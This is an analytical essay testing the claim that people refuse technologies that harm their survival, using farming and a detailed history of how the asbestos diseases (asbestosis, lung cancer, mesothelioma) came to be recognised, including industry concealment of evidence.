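# Do societies adopt technologies that harm their survival? Unrecognised danger, asbestos and advanced AI

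## The claim that people refuse harmful technologies

Some people conclude from the history of technology that we can presume a widely used technology is beneficial. They argue that if a technology did more harm than good to human survival, people would not adopt it or would soon abandon it. This is the refusal claim. It matters mainly because it places the burden of proof on critics of a widely used technology, who must show that it does harm, rather than on its makers to show that it is safe.

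Asbestos, a fire-resistant fibrous mineral, is the standard counterexample to this claim. Builders and manufacturers used it for decades before those in charge accepted how dangerous its dust was. Macmillan's *The risks of asbestos dust*, a textbook caption, attributes hundreds of thousands of deaths to the delay in protecting workers.

A single case like this refutes the claim that people always refuse harmful technologies, but not the weaker claim that they usually do. It also does not show which step of the reasoning went wrong. Finding that step requires laying out the reasoning in full.

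### The four premises

1. People adopt what they expect to benefit them (benefit).
2. People recognise harm while it is still small (recognition).
3. Those whom a technology would harm can refuse it (control).
4. Once people recognise the harm, they stop the use in time (reversal).

Therefore people do not adopt, or soon abandon, technologies that on average harm their survival.

"Recognition" here means the point when people who can act on evidence of a danger accept that evidence. This may be long after the first warning.

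The benefit premise seems the safest of the four, but it rules out only technologies that people already expect to be bad for them on the whole. In *The Political Economy of Technological Change*, the economic historian Mokyr (1997) gives a simple version of the premise for firms, in which a firm adopts a new technique if and only if it raises efficiency and profits. Mokyr states this view in order to question it against the historical record. Even if this view were right, a technology could deliver the profit a firm expects, or the warmth, speed or pleasure a household may expect, and still shorten lives. The argument therefore needs the other three premises, recognition, control and reversal, to rule out the remaining harmful technologies.

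Recognition can fail when harm appears long after the exposure that caused it, a delay known as latency. Control fails when the harm falls on people other than those who decide to use the technology, as when a factory owner chooses a process that fills the neighbours' air with smoke. Economists call this an external cost. Reversal fails when people know about the harm but carry on, or stop too late. When latency is long, it can be too late surprisingly early, because past exposure will go on causing deaths (committed harm) even if all use stops today.

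A society may keep using a harmful technology because nobody has recognised the danger, or because its government has recognised it and carries on regardless. These failures look the same from a distance, since people die in both cases, but they need different remedies. Better monitoring may help in the first case, but another study may change nothing in the second.

A failed premise shows that a harmful technology *can* spread, but not that harmful technologies usually do, since people sometimes drop a dangerous product they believe to be safe because a cheaper one comes along. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that each premise holds for nine in ten harmful technologies, independently of the others. All four would then hold for 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 of them, or about 66 per cent, so up to about a third could spread even though each premise is usually true. Nobody knows the real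 proportions, and the premises are probably not independent, because a firm that profits from a product has reason both to hide evidence and to fight a ban.

### Why technology has been good on average so far

The economist Matt Clancy, who reviews research on innovation in *New Things Under the Sun*, defends a related but more cautious claim, that technology has so far done more good than harm. He offers three reasons.

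One argument for this claim is that invention takes work, and people do not work unless they expect to gain. An inventor gains by using the invention or by trading it, and trade requires something other people want. Inventors therefore mostly try to make things they think will benefit somebody.

Clancy's next reason is that people who want to do harm have more trouble finding collaborators. Frontier research needs ever larger teams of specialists. Someone with a benevolent project can advertise for collaborators and talk freely about the work, while someone who wants to build a tool of harm or oppression has to recruit in secret or risk that others will try to stop them.

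Finally, the people who police harmful projects also get better tools as technology advances. Clancy mentions wiretaps, satellite surveillance and wastewater monitoring for new pathogens. Because working openly is easier than working in secret, he expects the better tools to go disproportionately to those who represent the common interest, at least in a democracy.

He writes that these tendencies have "never been strong enough to guarantee technology is always good". His exceptions are fossil fuels, whose carbon emissions did harm that people had not appreciated; military research, in which large organisations cooperate successfully in secret; and authoritarian organisations that use technology to oppress. He also worries that artificial intelligence could let one person or a small group do work that used to require a large team, which would make harmful projects much easier to carry out.

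The point about inventors' motives supports the refusal claim's benefit premise. The points about collaborators and policing apply to people who intend harm, not to a product that everyone involved believes to be safe. Its developers recruit openly, its customers want it, and the police have no reason to investigate. Clancy's fossil fuel exception is a case of this kind. He is also concerned with human flourishing, which is broader than survival and which he thinks material living standards tend to promote. He reviews economic models in which people knowingly accept some risk of death in return for higher income.

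### What "harmful on average" means

The phrase "on average" has at least three readings, and people who argue about the refusal claim can easily slide from one to another.

The claim may refer to the expected effect of one technology, which is the sum of its possible effects, each weighted by its probability. For example, if a technology has a 99 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 1 per cent chance of killing a million people, its expected effect is 990 lives saved minus 10,000 lost, or a net loss of 9,010. The technology is harmful in expectation even though it will very probably turn out well, so a run of good years would be weak evidence that adopting it was wise.

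It may instead refer to the effect averaged over the people exposed. A medicine that cures 999 patients and kills one helps its patients on average. The average can hide serious harm to a small group, such as the workers who make a product that is harmless to its buyers, and it leaves out anyone harmed without being exposed to the product.

Or it may refer to the average over all technologies that people have adopted, which is the subject of Clancy's argument. On this reading the record looks very good. A *Rockwell Lecture* at the University of Houston cites a 1996 estimate by White and Preston that about half of the Americans then alive would have died earlier or never been born without improvements in survival. Two-thirds of the effect came from lower mortality before the age of 15. Much of the improvement, though not all, came from technology. White and Preston warned that their average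 "cannot be assigned to individuals", and it cannot be assigned to individual technologies either. If 99 inventions save 1,000 lives each and one kills 50,000 people, the hundred together still save a net 49,000 lives.

The claim that people refuse harmful technologies is about individual technologies, so it depends on each technology's expected effect on everyone, including people who don't use it. A technology does *net harm to survival* if, after counting the lives it saves, it leads to more deaths or a greater chance that a society ends than if people had not adopted it.

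In *AI and Asbestos*, Bjarnason calls it a rationalisation to offset harm in one place against benefit in another, because the destruction still happens and usually nobody has concrete evidence of the benefit. This is a fair objection to careless accounting and to asking one group to bear harm for another's benefit. But testing a claim about average harm still requires adding up both the harms and the benefits.

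The definition covers harm to individuals and harm to a society's continued existence, which do not always occur together. A product may kill thousands of people every year while the society keeps growing, whereas the mere existence of a weapon may raise the chance that the society ends, even if the weapon stays in storage for decades and kills nobody.

People can judge a technology only by the evidence they have when they adopt it. If later research reveals a serious harm, the technology was doing net harm all along, but its adopters were not necessarily foolish or reckless. The claim that people refuse harmful technologies is compatible with such honest mistakes, provided that people then learn quickly and stop.

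### Farming as a test of the definitions

Farming began about 12,000 years ago in the Fertile Crescent and later spread to or arose independently in much of the world. It is a difficult case because it may have harmed many early farmers while helping farming societies grow.

The evidence of harm comes largely from skeletons, especially their height, because children who are ill or underfed tend to become shorter adults. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture*, a review article, cites 14 analyses from Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas that found height fell as populations changed to farming. It also cites regions where height stayed level or rose.

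Early farmers might also have been short by descent, since genes affect height and migration greatly changed the population of prehistoric Europe. In *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the effect of genes from other causes. They studied 167 prehistoric Europeans for whom they had both DNA and an estimate of height from the long bones: 23 from before farming, 46 from the Neolithic (the period of the first farmers) and 98 from later periods. They used genetic variants associated with height in modern Europeans to predict each person's height, then compared the prediction with the estimate from the bones. Relative to these predictions, the Neolithic group was 3.82 cm shorter than the earlier hunter-gatherers (P = 0.040, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time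 in 25) and 2.21 cm shorter than the people who came after (P = 0.068).

This result is suggestive but not robust. The genetic score accounted for only about 8 per cent of the variation in height. When Marciniak and colleagues added broader measures of ancestry to their model, the gap with the hunter-gatherers shrank to 2.82 cm (P = 0.12) and the gap with later people to 0.38 cm. They think this adjustment overcorrects, because ancestry and the genes for height overlap, but they still advise caution about the main result.

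Results from other samples differ. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) reports measurements of 407 adults from central and south-eastern Europe. The early farmers were smaller than both the foragers before them and the farmers after them, and body size took thousands of years to recover. But the foragers came from two semi-settled fishing communities on the Danube, which may have lived unusually well. *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions* (Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues, 2023) covers 3,507 skeletons from 366 sites in seven regions. In some regions, people were already getting shorter before farming began. In the Levant and China, where people domesticated plants locally and mixed foraging with farming for a long time, body size stayed fairly stable.

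The most direct challenge comes from Micó Pérez, Oliart Caravatti and colleagues (2025). In *Effects of ancestry, agriculture, and lactase persistence on the stature of prehistoric Europeans*, they used thigh-bone length and DNA from 659 individuals, about four times as many as Marciniak and colleagues had. They found Neolithic people "only modestly shorter" than their predecessors, and attribute at least part of the difference to genes.

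The dispute over height depends on a more basic one, about whether the health of a living population can be inferred from its dead. Bioarchaeologists call the difficulty the osteological paradox, after a 1992 paper by Wood and colleagues. At any given age, the people who die are likely to have been sicker than those who live on, so a cemetery is a biased sample. Bone also takes time to scar, so someone who survives an infection for years may leave a more heavily marked skeleton than someone who dies of it quickly. A healthier population can therefore leave sicker-looking skeletons, as McFadden, Anderson and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Optimism to Opportunity*. Marciniak and colleagues met a similar puzzle when they found at least one sign of stress, mostly from childhood, in 14 of 18 Neolithic skeletons but also in 12 of 13 from the Bronze Age, by which time height had recovered.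 Some researchers now look for the same marks in living people. *Childhood skeletal lesions common in prehistory are present in living forager-farmers* (2025) links porous skull lesions to markers of immune function in adults, which gives some reason to think the lesions do reflect health.

The evidence that farming populations grew is stronger. In *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014) analysed 101 cemeteries and 8,023 radiocarbon dates from 24 regions. Among skeletons aged five and over, the median share aged 5 to 19 rose from 16 per cent before farming to 27 per cent after it began. Demographers take this as a sign of higher fertility, because a population with many births has more young people, and so more young people among its dead. The number of radiocarbon dates, a rough proxy for population size, rose at farming sites and fell sharply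 at forager sites.

*Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* gives the usual explanation. Cereals and settled life first raised fertility, and populations grew by 1 to 2 per cent a year. Then new infections, contaminated surroundings, shorter breastfeeding and a poorer diet raised mortality until it matched the birth rate and growth stopped. Foragers declined over a very long period, and *Alcohol consumption, life history and extinction risk among Raute hunter–gatherers from Nepal* links the disappearance of many such groups to pressure from neighbouring farmers and towns.

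The useful measure of whether farming did net harm to survival is each person's risk of dying early, because a population with more births will have more deaths in any case. If that risk rose, as the usual explanation implies, farming harmed many of the people who practised it, at least for some centuries, but improved the prospects of their societies. The benefit to societies also depends on the period considered. Downey and colleagues found that the boom gave way within centuries to a general pattern of collapse in the radiocarbon record, although the matching dip in their cemetery data was not statistically significant.

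It is also doubtful that early farmers could have refused farming. Where health declined over many generations, nobody could compare life before and after, and a band that kept foraging would still have had growing numbers of farmers as neighbours. These are inferences, since nobody left a record of the choice, but if they are correct, the first is a failure of recognition and the second a failure of control.

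### How the date and the substitute change the verdict

An invented example shows the dependence on dates. Suppose that builders adopt a fireproof material in year 1 and continue to use it at a steady rate. Each year of use saves 100 lives in fires that year and causes 300 deaths from disease thirty years later.

| End of year | Lives saved so far | Deaths so far | Balance so far | Deaths still to come if use stops now | Final balance if use stops now |
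|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0 | +1,000 | 3,000 | −2,000 |
| 30 | 3,000 | 0 | +3,000 | 9,000 | −6,000 |
| 45 | 4,500 | 4,500 | 0 | 9,000 | −9,000 |
| 60 | 6,000 | 9,000 | −3,000 | 9,000 | −12,000 |

Each year of use causes a net loss of 200 lives, starting with the first. But someone who counts only the deaths that have already happened will see a growing benefit for thirty years, and will not see a net loss until after year 45. By the end of year 30 the material has killed nobody, but 9,000 people will later die of it even if its use stops then. Someone who adopted it in year 1 without knowing about the disease would have expected a gain of 100 lives a year, which was reasonable on the evidence available.

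Whether the material does net harm also depends on the unit used. If each person saved from a fire would have lived another 45 years, and each person who dies of the disease loses 15, then a year of use would save 4,500 years of life and lose the same number, for no net harm. But this report defines net harm by deaths, and by that measure the material would do net harm, because a year of use would prevent 100 deaths and cause 300.

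All of these figures compare the material with having no fireproofing at all. If builders could have used a safe substitute that saves 90 lives a year, the material would save only 10 more lives a year than the substitute while causing 300 later deaths, so the net loss would rise from 200 lives a year to 290. If the only realistic alternative was a worse product that saves 50 lives a year and causes 400 later deaths, that product would have a net loss of 350 lives a year. Adopting the material would then have done net good, because it spares 150 lives a year compared with the worse product, though it kills as many people as before. The right comparison can also change while the material is in use. If the worse product is the only alternative in year 1 and the safe substitute reaches the market in year 20, builders were right to adopt the material but should switch to the substitute once it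 is available.

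## How the danger of asbestos became known

Asbestosis was the first disease that doctors traced to asbestos dust. A British factory inspector reported the danger in 1898, and the government accepted it in 1930. Experts did not generally accept the full cancer danger until about 1964, and some asbestos firms held evidence back. People who cite asbestos against the refusal claim often say that its danger stayed hidden until it was too late. If so, the argument failed at the recognition premise. That account is mostly wrong for asbestosis, but it fits the cancers better.

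### The mineral and its diseases

Asbestos is a family of fibrous silicate minerals (compounds of silicon and oxygen). Scientific American's *Asbestos Revisited* (1997) lists softness, flexibility and fire resistance among the material's attractions. Workers could spin and weave it into cloth that would not burn, pack it round boilers and steam pipes, or press it into brake linings. Industry used three main types: chrysotile (white asbestos), crocidolite (blue) and amosite (brown). Chrysotile mining began at Thetford in Canada in 1879, and within 20 years manufacturers had developed more than 100 asbestos products, according to *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg's chapter in the European Environment Agency's 2001 report *Late lessons from early warnings*.

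The fibres are dangerous because they split lengthwise into much finer ones. A strand as wide as a human hair is a bundle of about two million fibrils, which wear and handling can release into the air. The finest are invisible, float for a long time and travel deep into the lungs. The body cannot easily dissolve or clear them, and the inflammation around them can continue for years after exposure ends. How this leads to cancer is less clear. Gee and Greenberg noted that many questions about the biological mechanism remained open despite a huge amount of research.

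Asbestosis is a scarring of the lungs that makes breathing progressively harder and can end in lung or heart failure. It usually develops after ten or more years of exposure, and the time to death depends heavily on how much dust a person breathes in. *A Further Study of the Incidence of Cancer of the Lung* (Kennaway and Kennaway, 1947) reported that 75 people died of asbestosis in England and Wales between 1939 and 1944, after an average of 15 years' employment. Among American insulation workers, whose exposure was lighter and intermittent, deaths from asbestosis came an average of 45.8 years after first exposure.

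Lung cancer from asbestos typically appears 20 to 25 years after first exposure. It looks the same as lung cancer from smoking, and the two causes multiply each other's effect. Gee and Greenberg cite a 1979 study in which asbestos alone raised the risk about fivefold, smoking alone about tenfold, and the two together more than fiftyfold.

Mesothelioma is a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. It is normally very rare, and most patients die within a year. It takes the longest of the three diseases to appear, about 40 years on average. It also needs the least exposure, and a few months in the dust can be enough to cause it.

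### From the first warning to official acceptance, 1898–1931

Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, described asbestos work and three other dusty trades in her report for 1898. She wrote that doctors had blamed asbestos work for cases of damage to the lungs and bronchial tubes, but she did not say how many. The government's medical inspector had put the dust under a microscope and found sharp, jagged particles like glass.

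Deane also explained why better proof would be hard to get. She observed that some old workers survive and seem to thrive even in a very unhealthy trade, so only a comparison of death rates would be convincing. Inspectors, she added, had neither the time nor the opportunity to collect this evidence for a single factory. Women inspectors made similar observations about asbestos in 1909 and 1910. Their reports circulated widely among politicians and officials, who neither refuted them nor acted on them.

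In 1899 a 33-year-old man went to see Montague Murray, a doctor at Charing Cross Hospital in London. He had worked with asbestos for fourteen years, ten of them in the carding room, where machines combed out the fibre. He told Murray that he was the only survivor of the ten people working there when he started, and that the others had died at around thirty. After the patient died, Murray found spicules of asbestos in his lungs and scarring that tuberculosis had not caused (Regan, 1971, *A Study of Pulmonary Function in Asbestosis*).

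Murray described the case in 1906 to a government committee that was deciding which industrial diseases should qualify for compensation. He made clear that he had only the patient's word for the nine other deaths, and nobody checked. He also told the committee that employers were now said to take considerable trouble over the dust, so the disease was less likely than before. The committee left asbestos off its list. In the same year a French factory inspector, Auribault, reported some 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work and proposed equipment to capture the dust at its source. His report had as little effect as Murray's evidence.

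According to Regan, the British Home Office studied 40 asbestos workers in 1910 and 1911 and found no evidence of a serious hazard. A survey that small could easily miss a slow disease in a young industry, especially if the sickest workers had already left. In 1912 J. M. Beattie showed that inhaled asbestos dust scarred the lungs of animals. Factory inspectors pressed for exhaust ventilation in the dustiest processes, but official inquiries in 1912 and 1917 again found too little evidence to justify further measures.

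By 1918, insurance companies in the United States and Canada were declining to cover asbestos workers because they assumed that working conditions in the industry were harmful. *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* mentions another early sign, a 1918 American report of X-ray changes in 15 people who had worked with asbestos. Insurers needed less proof than governments did because they could refuse a customer on suspicion at little cost. A government that wanted to restrict a trade had to justify the restriction to employers.

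The next important case was that of Nellie Kershaw, a textile worker from Rochdale in northern England, where Turner Brothers had its factory. She died in 1924 at 33, 20 years after she first worked with asbestos. Her inquest was the first on an asbestos worker. Her doctor, Joss, gave the cause of death as asbestos poisoning and said he saw 10 to 12 such cases a year. The pathologist W. E. Cooke examined her lungs, confirmed that they were scarred and described the case in the *British Medical Journal*.

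Cases like this were hard to attribute to asbestos because asbestos workers also caught tuberculosis and pneumonia, which were common and also damaged the lungs. In 1928 H. E. Seiler, the medical officer of health for Glasgow, reported the case of a worker who had scarred lungs but neither tuberculosis nor pneumonia. David Ozonoff, a writer on public health, calls this a "pure" case. As other cases appeared in the medical press, the government ordered a proper survey.

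Edward Merewether, a medical inspector of factories, and Charles Price, an engineer, published their *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs* in 1930. Merewether examined 363 textile workers and found asbestosis in about a quarter of them. Nobody with less than four years in the trade had it. Gee and Greenberg report that 66 per cent of those with 20 years or more had the disease, while Ozonoff gives 80 per cent. The survey probably understated the problem, because Merewether examined only people who were still at work and missed those who had become too sick to continue.

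A dose-response pattern, in which longer exposure goes with more disease, was much harder to dismiss than a series of individual patients. The covering letter sent to the Home Secretary with Merewether and Price's report on 17 March 1930 accepted as established that breathing asbestos dust over several years causes a serious type of lung fibrosis. The report went before Parliament a week later. In 1931 Britain introduced the world's first regulations on asbestos dust, along with medical checks and compensation for asbestosis.

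This counts as recognition, but only of one disease in one country, and it came 32 years after Deane's warning. The delay may be partly because the trade was small. The 1921 census, cited in Peter Bartrip's *Too little too late*, counted only 3,762 people in the British asbestos industry. Few of them can have worked in it for 20 years, and a local doctor might see a handful of sick asbestos workers among many patients whose lung disease had other causes.

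### Lung cancer

The 1931 regulations made the next discovery harder to interpret. If dust levels had fallen, any disease that appeared afterwards might be the result of conditions that no longer existed. Nobody could say precisely how far the levels had fallen. *Mortality from Lung Cancer and Other Causes among Workers* (Knox, Holmes and colleagues, 1968) describes a textile factory where dust measurements began only in 1951, and the methods used over the years did not give directly comparable results.

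The first evidence linking asbestos to cancer came from autopsies. In 1935 Lynch and Smith in the United States and Gloyne in Britain each published cases of lung cancer in people with asbestosis. Three German papers and an Austrian review followed in 1938, according to *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer*. Two of the German researchers, Nordmann and Sorge, thought that about 12 per cent of asbestosis patients might develop lung cancer, and they produced lung tumours in mice that inhaled chrysotile.

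Germany accepted this evidence. In 1943 its government made lung cancer a compensable disease for workers who had any degree of asbestosis, and *A study of lung cancer mortality in asbestos workers* (Greenberg, 1999) describes a scientific consensus there by that year that asbestos was the cause. Lung cancer was still fairly uncommon in the general population, which helped because even a small cluster stood out. As smoking-related cancer rose over the following decades, the asbestos cases became harder to pick out.

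Elsewhere, experts continued to disagree about whether asbestosis was linked to lung cancer. Cureton (1948), in *Squamous Cell Carcinoma Occurring in Asbestosis of the Lung*, compared three reviews. Homburger had looked at nineteen known cases and found no reliable answer, Wedler thought the rate of cancer was significantly high, and Kennaway and Kennaway left the matter open. Cureton attributed the disagreement to the small number of asbestos workers and the shortage of published autopsies.

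The early deaths from asbestosis may also have hidden the cancers. If those who died of asbestosis had worked for only 15 years on average, many of the most heavily exposed people probably died before they could develop a cancer that takes 20 to 25 years to appear. Cleaner factories would then have let more workers live long enough to develop one.

By the late 1940s official figures supported the German findings. In the medical section of the Chief Inspector of Factories' annual report for 1947, Merewether reported that 13.2 per cent of people who died with asbestosis had cancer of the lung or pleura (the lining around the lungs), compared with 1.32 per cent of those with silicosis, the equivalent disease caused by stone dust. In 1949 an American medical journal published *Asbestosis and Cancer of the Lung*, which called the cancer a probable occupational hazard and asked doctors to pay more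 attention to it. It cited Wedler, and Nordmann and Sorge, so American readers had access to the German findings.

Percentages based on autopsies may overstate how common cancer was, because doctors are more likely to request an autopsy for an unusual or complicated death. They also give little indication of a worker's risk, because they leave out everyone who is still alive. To avoid both problems, researchers had to follow everyone on a complete list of workers and compare the number of deaths with the number expected from rates in the general population.

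Turner Brothers' own doctor, J. F. Knox, had tried three times to find out whether workers in the Rochdale district were dying of lung cancer and had found no evidence that they were. He admitted that he knew nothing about statistics. In 1953 the firm asked Richard Doll, an independent epidemiologist, to investigate.

Doll (1955), in *Mortality from Lung Cancer in Asbestos Workers*, followed 113 men who had worked for at least 20 years in jobs that probably exposed them to asbestos dust. At the death rates of the whole male population, 15.4 of them would have died, but 39 did. Eleven died of lung cancer, compared with 0.8 expected, and microscopic examination confirmed all eleven cancers. The group was small, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

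Doll's result established the hazard for men who had worked in heavy dust, but not whether the cleaner factories were safe. Someone who started work when the regulations came in would have had about 22 years' exposure by 1953, which is barely long enough for the cancer to appear. Gee and Greenberg call this problem the "latency lacuna". By the time the evidence about one level of dust comes in, the level has fallen again, and the industry can say the evidence is out of date. In 1906, Montague Murray had made essentially the same assumption about improved conditions. The British government did not compensate people for asbestos lung cancer until about 30 years after Doll's paper, and then only if they also had asbestosis.

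### Mesothelioma

In the 1940s and 1950s, doctors saw mesothelioma in a few people who had been exposed to asbestos, but some pathologists doubted that it was a separate disease and thought the tumours had spread from cancers elsewhere in the body. Evidence from the Northern Cape in South Africa, where companies mined crocidolite, changed this view.

In 1956 C. A. Sleggs, a doctor at a hospital in Kimberley, was treating patients with severe thickening of the pleura. His hospital received suspected tuberculosis cases from the mining area. Biopsies from two patients showed mesothelioma, and Sleggs became alarmed as more cases followed. The patients included housewives, farmers, cattle herders, an insurance agent and an accountant, and none was working in an asbestos mine at the time, so their occupations gave little clue to the cause.

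Sleggs and his colleagues reviewed where each patient had lived and worked. *Diffuse Pleural Mesothelioma and Asbestos Exposure in the North Western Cape Province* (Wagner, Sleggs and Marchand, 1960) described 33 cases, all but one with probable exposure to crocidolite. Some patients had played on the waste dumps as children. One patient, an accountant, had left the mining district at the age of seven, and his only later contact with asbestos was auditing a mine's books. The disease seemed to appear 20 to 40 years or more after exposure. By the end of June 1960 there were 47 cases, 45 of them with possible exposure.

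Wagner and colleagues called their own pathological evidence "not conclusive". They had found signs of asbestos in the lungs of only eight of the 33 patients, though for most of the others they had no lung tissue to examine. They also had no comparison group for the patients' exposure histories, and many healthy people in a district full of asbestos mines would have had similar histories. Something else in the local environment might have been responsible. But four of the patients had apparently never been in the district and had handled asbestos at work: two maintained locomotive boilers, one maintained steam pipes and one made fireproof clothing. Pathologists in Johannesburg had also seen no other mesothelioma in 10,000 lungs over five years.

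Wagner and colleagues also had evidence that did not fit. They found no mesothelioma in the lungs of 20 asbestos miners from the Cape field, or in 24 cases of asbestosis from another mining area in the Transvaal. They suggested that not enough time had passed since exposure, which was plausible given the delay they had seen, but in 1960 it was still a guess.

Muriel Newhouse and Hilda Thompson (1965) supplied the missing comparison by obtaining full histories for 76 mesothelioma patients from the London Hospital and 76 patients with other diseases. Forty of the mesothelioma patients had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did, compared with nine of those with other diseases. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand times. Gee and Greenberg report that about a third of the remaining mesothelioma patients had lived within half a mile of an asbestos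 factory. The hospital recorded its first death from mesothelioma in 1917, but nearly half of the deaths in the series came between 1960 and 1964.

### The insulation workers

Almost all earlier studies of workers covered mines and factories. But most people who handled asbestos worked with the finished product, and by the early 1960s the world was using about five times as much asbestos as it had 30 years earlier. Irving Selikoff, a chest doctor in New York, had noticed asbestos disease in 15 of 17 patients from one factory. The company refused him access to its records, so he turned to a trade union.

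The union's records were of insulation workers in the New York area, who covered pipes and boilers with materials that often contained only 2 to 20 per cent asbestos. These workers were well suited to a long study because they rarely changed trade, and the union kept track of every member, including those who retired or took other work. For *Asbestos Exposure and Neoplasia*, Selikoff, Churg and Hammond (1964) identified all 632 men who were members at the end of 1942 and followed them for 20 years. The researchers counted each man's years in the study only from 20 years after his first exposure, then used the death rates of American white men of the same ages in the same years to calculate how many deaths to expect.

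| Period | Deaths from all causes | Expected | Deaths from cancer of the lung or pleura | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1943–47 | 28 | 39.7 | 6 | 0.8 |
| 1948–52 | 54 | 50.8 | 8 | 1.4 |
| 1953–57 | 85 | 56.6 | 13 | 2.0 |
| 1958–62 | 88 | 54.4 | 18 | 2.4 |
| Whole period | 255 | 203.5 | 45 | 6.6 |

For the first five years the men seemed healthier than average. Selikoff and colleagues explained that people too ill to work had dropped out before the study began, which gave the group an initial advantage that wore off over time. Someone who looked only at total deaths up to 1947 could have concluded that insulation work was safe, although there was already an excess of cancer among the men.

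Smoking was the obvious alternative explanation. Selikoff and colleagues did not know the smoking habits of the men who had died, but they could estimate how much smoking could have raised the lung cancer rate. If every man in the group had smoked at least a pack a day, the rate would have been about 3.4 times the national rate. It was actually 6.8 times. Interviews with 320 of the survivors also showed that many had never smoked cigarettes regularly.

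Four of the 255 men who died had mesothelioma, a very high number for such a rare tumour, and twelve died of asbestosis. Cancer of the stomach, colon or rectum killed 29, against 9.4 expected, but Selikoff and colleagues were more cautious about this result, treating it as a possible link to asbestos. They warned that electricians, plumbers, carpenters and others on the same site were exposed to the same dust as insulation workers. They also cited a Finnish survey as a sign that exposure might reach beyond the worksite. It found calcified patches on the pleura, of a type common in asbestos workers, in 499 of 6,312 people living near an asbestos mine but in none of 7,101 people in a similar area without one.

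In October 1964 the New York Academy of Sciences held a conference on the biological effects of asbestos, which *Asbestos-Related Disorders in Germany* calls historic and "course-changing". Selikoff and Newhouse both presented their results. According to Gee and Greenberg, that was the year most experts accepted that asbestos causes mesothelioma. Knox and his co-workers also reported at the conference on men from the regulated areas of the Rochdale factory, and suggested that the hazards to life there might have been completely eliminated. It was too early for their study to show this. The study also concerned the part of the industry with the best conditions, while the regulations did not cover insulation workers.

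### What the firms kept back

Much of what historians know about the asbestos companies comes from papers that sick workers' lawyers obtained for lawsuits, mostly from the 1970s onwards. The best-known are the letters of Sumner Simpson, president of the American firm Raybestos-Manhattan. In October 1935, after a trade magazine asked to publish something about asbestosis, Simpson wrote to Vandiver Brown, an attorney at the manufacturer Johns-Manville, that the less said about asbestos, the better for the firms. Brown agreed that asbestosis should get as little publicity as possible.

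The letters are good evidence that the firms wanted to keep American workers and customers from hearing about asbestosis, but they do not show that only the firms knew about it. By 1935, Merewether and Price's report had been on sale to the public in the British government's bookshops for five years.

The studies at the Saranac Laboratory in New York State are a more serious matter, because they concerned cancer before most experts accepted its link to asbestos. Asbestos companies paid for the laboratory's research on the dust, and its director, Le Roy Gardner, could not publish the results without their permission. In 1943 he told Johns-Manville that 9 of 11 mice that had inhaled chrysotile developed tumours, about six times the usual rate for such mice at the laboratory. Gardner died in 1946, and his successor, Arthur Vorwald, published a version of Gardner's asbestos research in 1951 without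 the cancer data.

Gerrit Schepers, who visited the laboratory in 1949 and later ran it, gives the fullest account of these events. In *Chronology of Asbestos Cancer Discoveries*, Schepers (1995) says he also found a file there with eleven human cases from the Quebec mines and mills, nine of lung cancer and two of mesothelioma. The mining association's lawyer had delivered them to Gardner in confidence. The company doctors in Quebec knew of only six lung cancers among about 6,000 current workers and were astonished to hear of the others. After Schepers mentioned the cases to them, Vorwald reprimanded him and the slides of the mice disappeared from the files. Brown asked him to withdraw his report to the South African government and, when he refused, flew to South Africa to try to retrieve it.

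Schepers had taken part in the events and was writing more than 40 years later, with his own and Gardner's reputations to defend. He was replying to Philip Enterline, an epidemiologist who had questioned whether Gardner found anything more than the benign lung tumours that mice often develop anyway. Schepers insists that most of the tumours were malignant, but Gardner's notes, which Schepers reprints, are less definite. One mouse clearly had a cancer that had spread to the liver and spleen. Gardner put a question mark against two other diagnoses, called one growth debatable and described several as adenomas, which are benign. He also had no control group of mice kept in clean air at the same time.

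The 1943 result was therefore a strong reason to repeat the experiment, but not proof that asbestos causes cancer. Gardner wanted to repeat it with mice less prone to tumours, and in 1951 the laboratory finally began running his design. After 14 months, 9.5 per cent of 179 mice in chrysotile dust had lung tumours, compared with 5.5 per cent of 181 mice in clean air, a difference small enough to be due to chance. By the time all the mice had died, according to Schepers, the risk was 5.7 times as high in the dust as in clean air. Vorwald left without finishing the report, and nobody published the results.

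The missing human cases may have mattered more than the mice. Selikoff and colleagues included a 1958 study of Quebec miners by Braun and Truan among the reasons for doubting a link with lung cancer. Braun and Truan, who did the study for the mining association, argued that autopsy figures did not represent asbestos workers as a whole. Schepers says that they counted 19 cancers among working miners but none of the cases from after retirement, and that the Saranac file held more than 70 of those by then. Braun and Truan probably did not know of the file. Because the cancer takes 20 years or more to develop, leaving out retired workers removes many of the people most likely to have it.

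In Britain, the directors of Turner Brothers tried to stop Doll from publishing his findings, although their firm had asked for the study. The paper still came out in 1955.

Writers disagree about how much these actions changed. *Ongoing downplaying of the carcinogenicity of chrysotile asbestos by vested interests* argues that industry manipulation delayed important knowledge about cancer. The economist John Kay criticises the secrecy at Turner & Newall, the parent company of Turner Brothers, and at Johns-Manville, but thinks the tragedy was not fundamentally anyone's fault and calls it a trick that nature played. R. Murray's chronology *Asbestos* (1990) similarly describes the ill effects as becoming apparent gradually.

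Kay is right that latency would have made the cancers hard to detect even if every firm had been honest, but that does not excuse withholding results that bore directly on the question. Secrecy can explain at most part of the delay over lung cancer. German experts reached their conclusion by 1943 without the Saranac files, and British and American doctors could read the published warnings of 1947 and 1949. The withheld results would have made those warnings harder to doubt, perhaps several years before Doll's study, though nobody can say how many. Concealment is a weaker explanation for the delay over mesothelioma. Two cases in a confidential file were worth following up, but there is no sign that anyone before Sleggs understood how little exposure could cause the disease.

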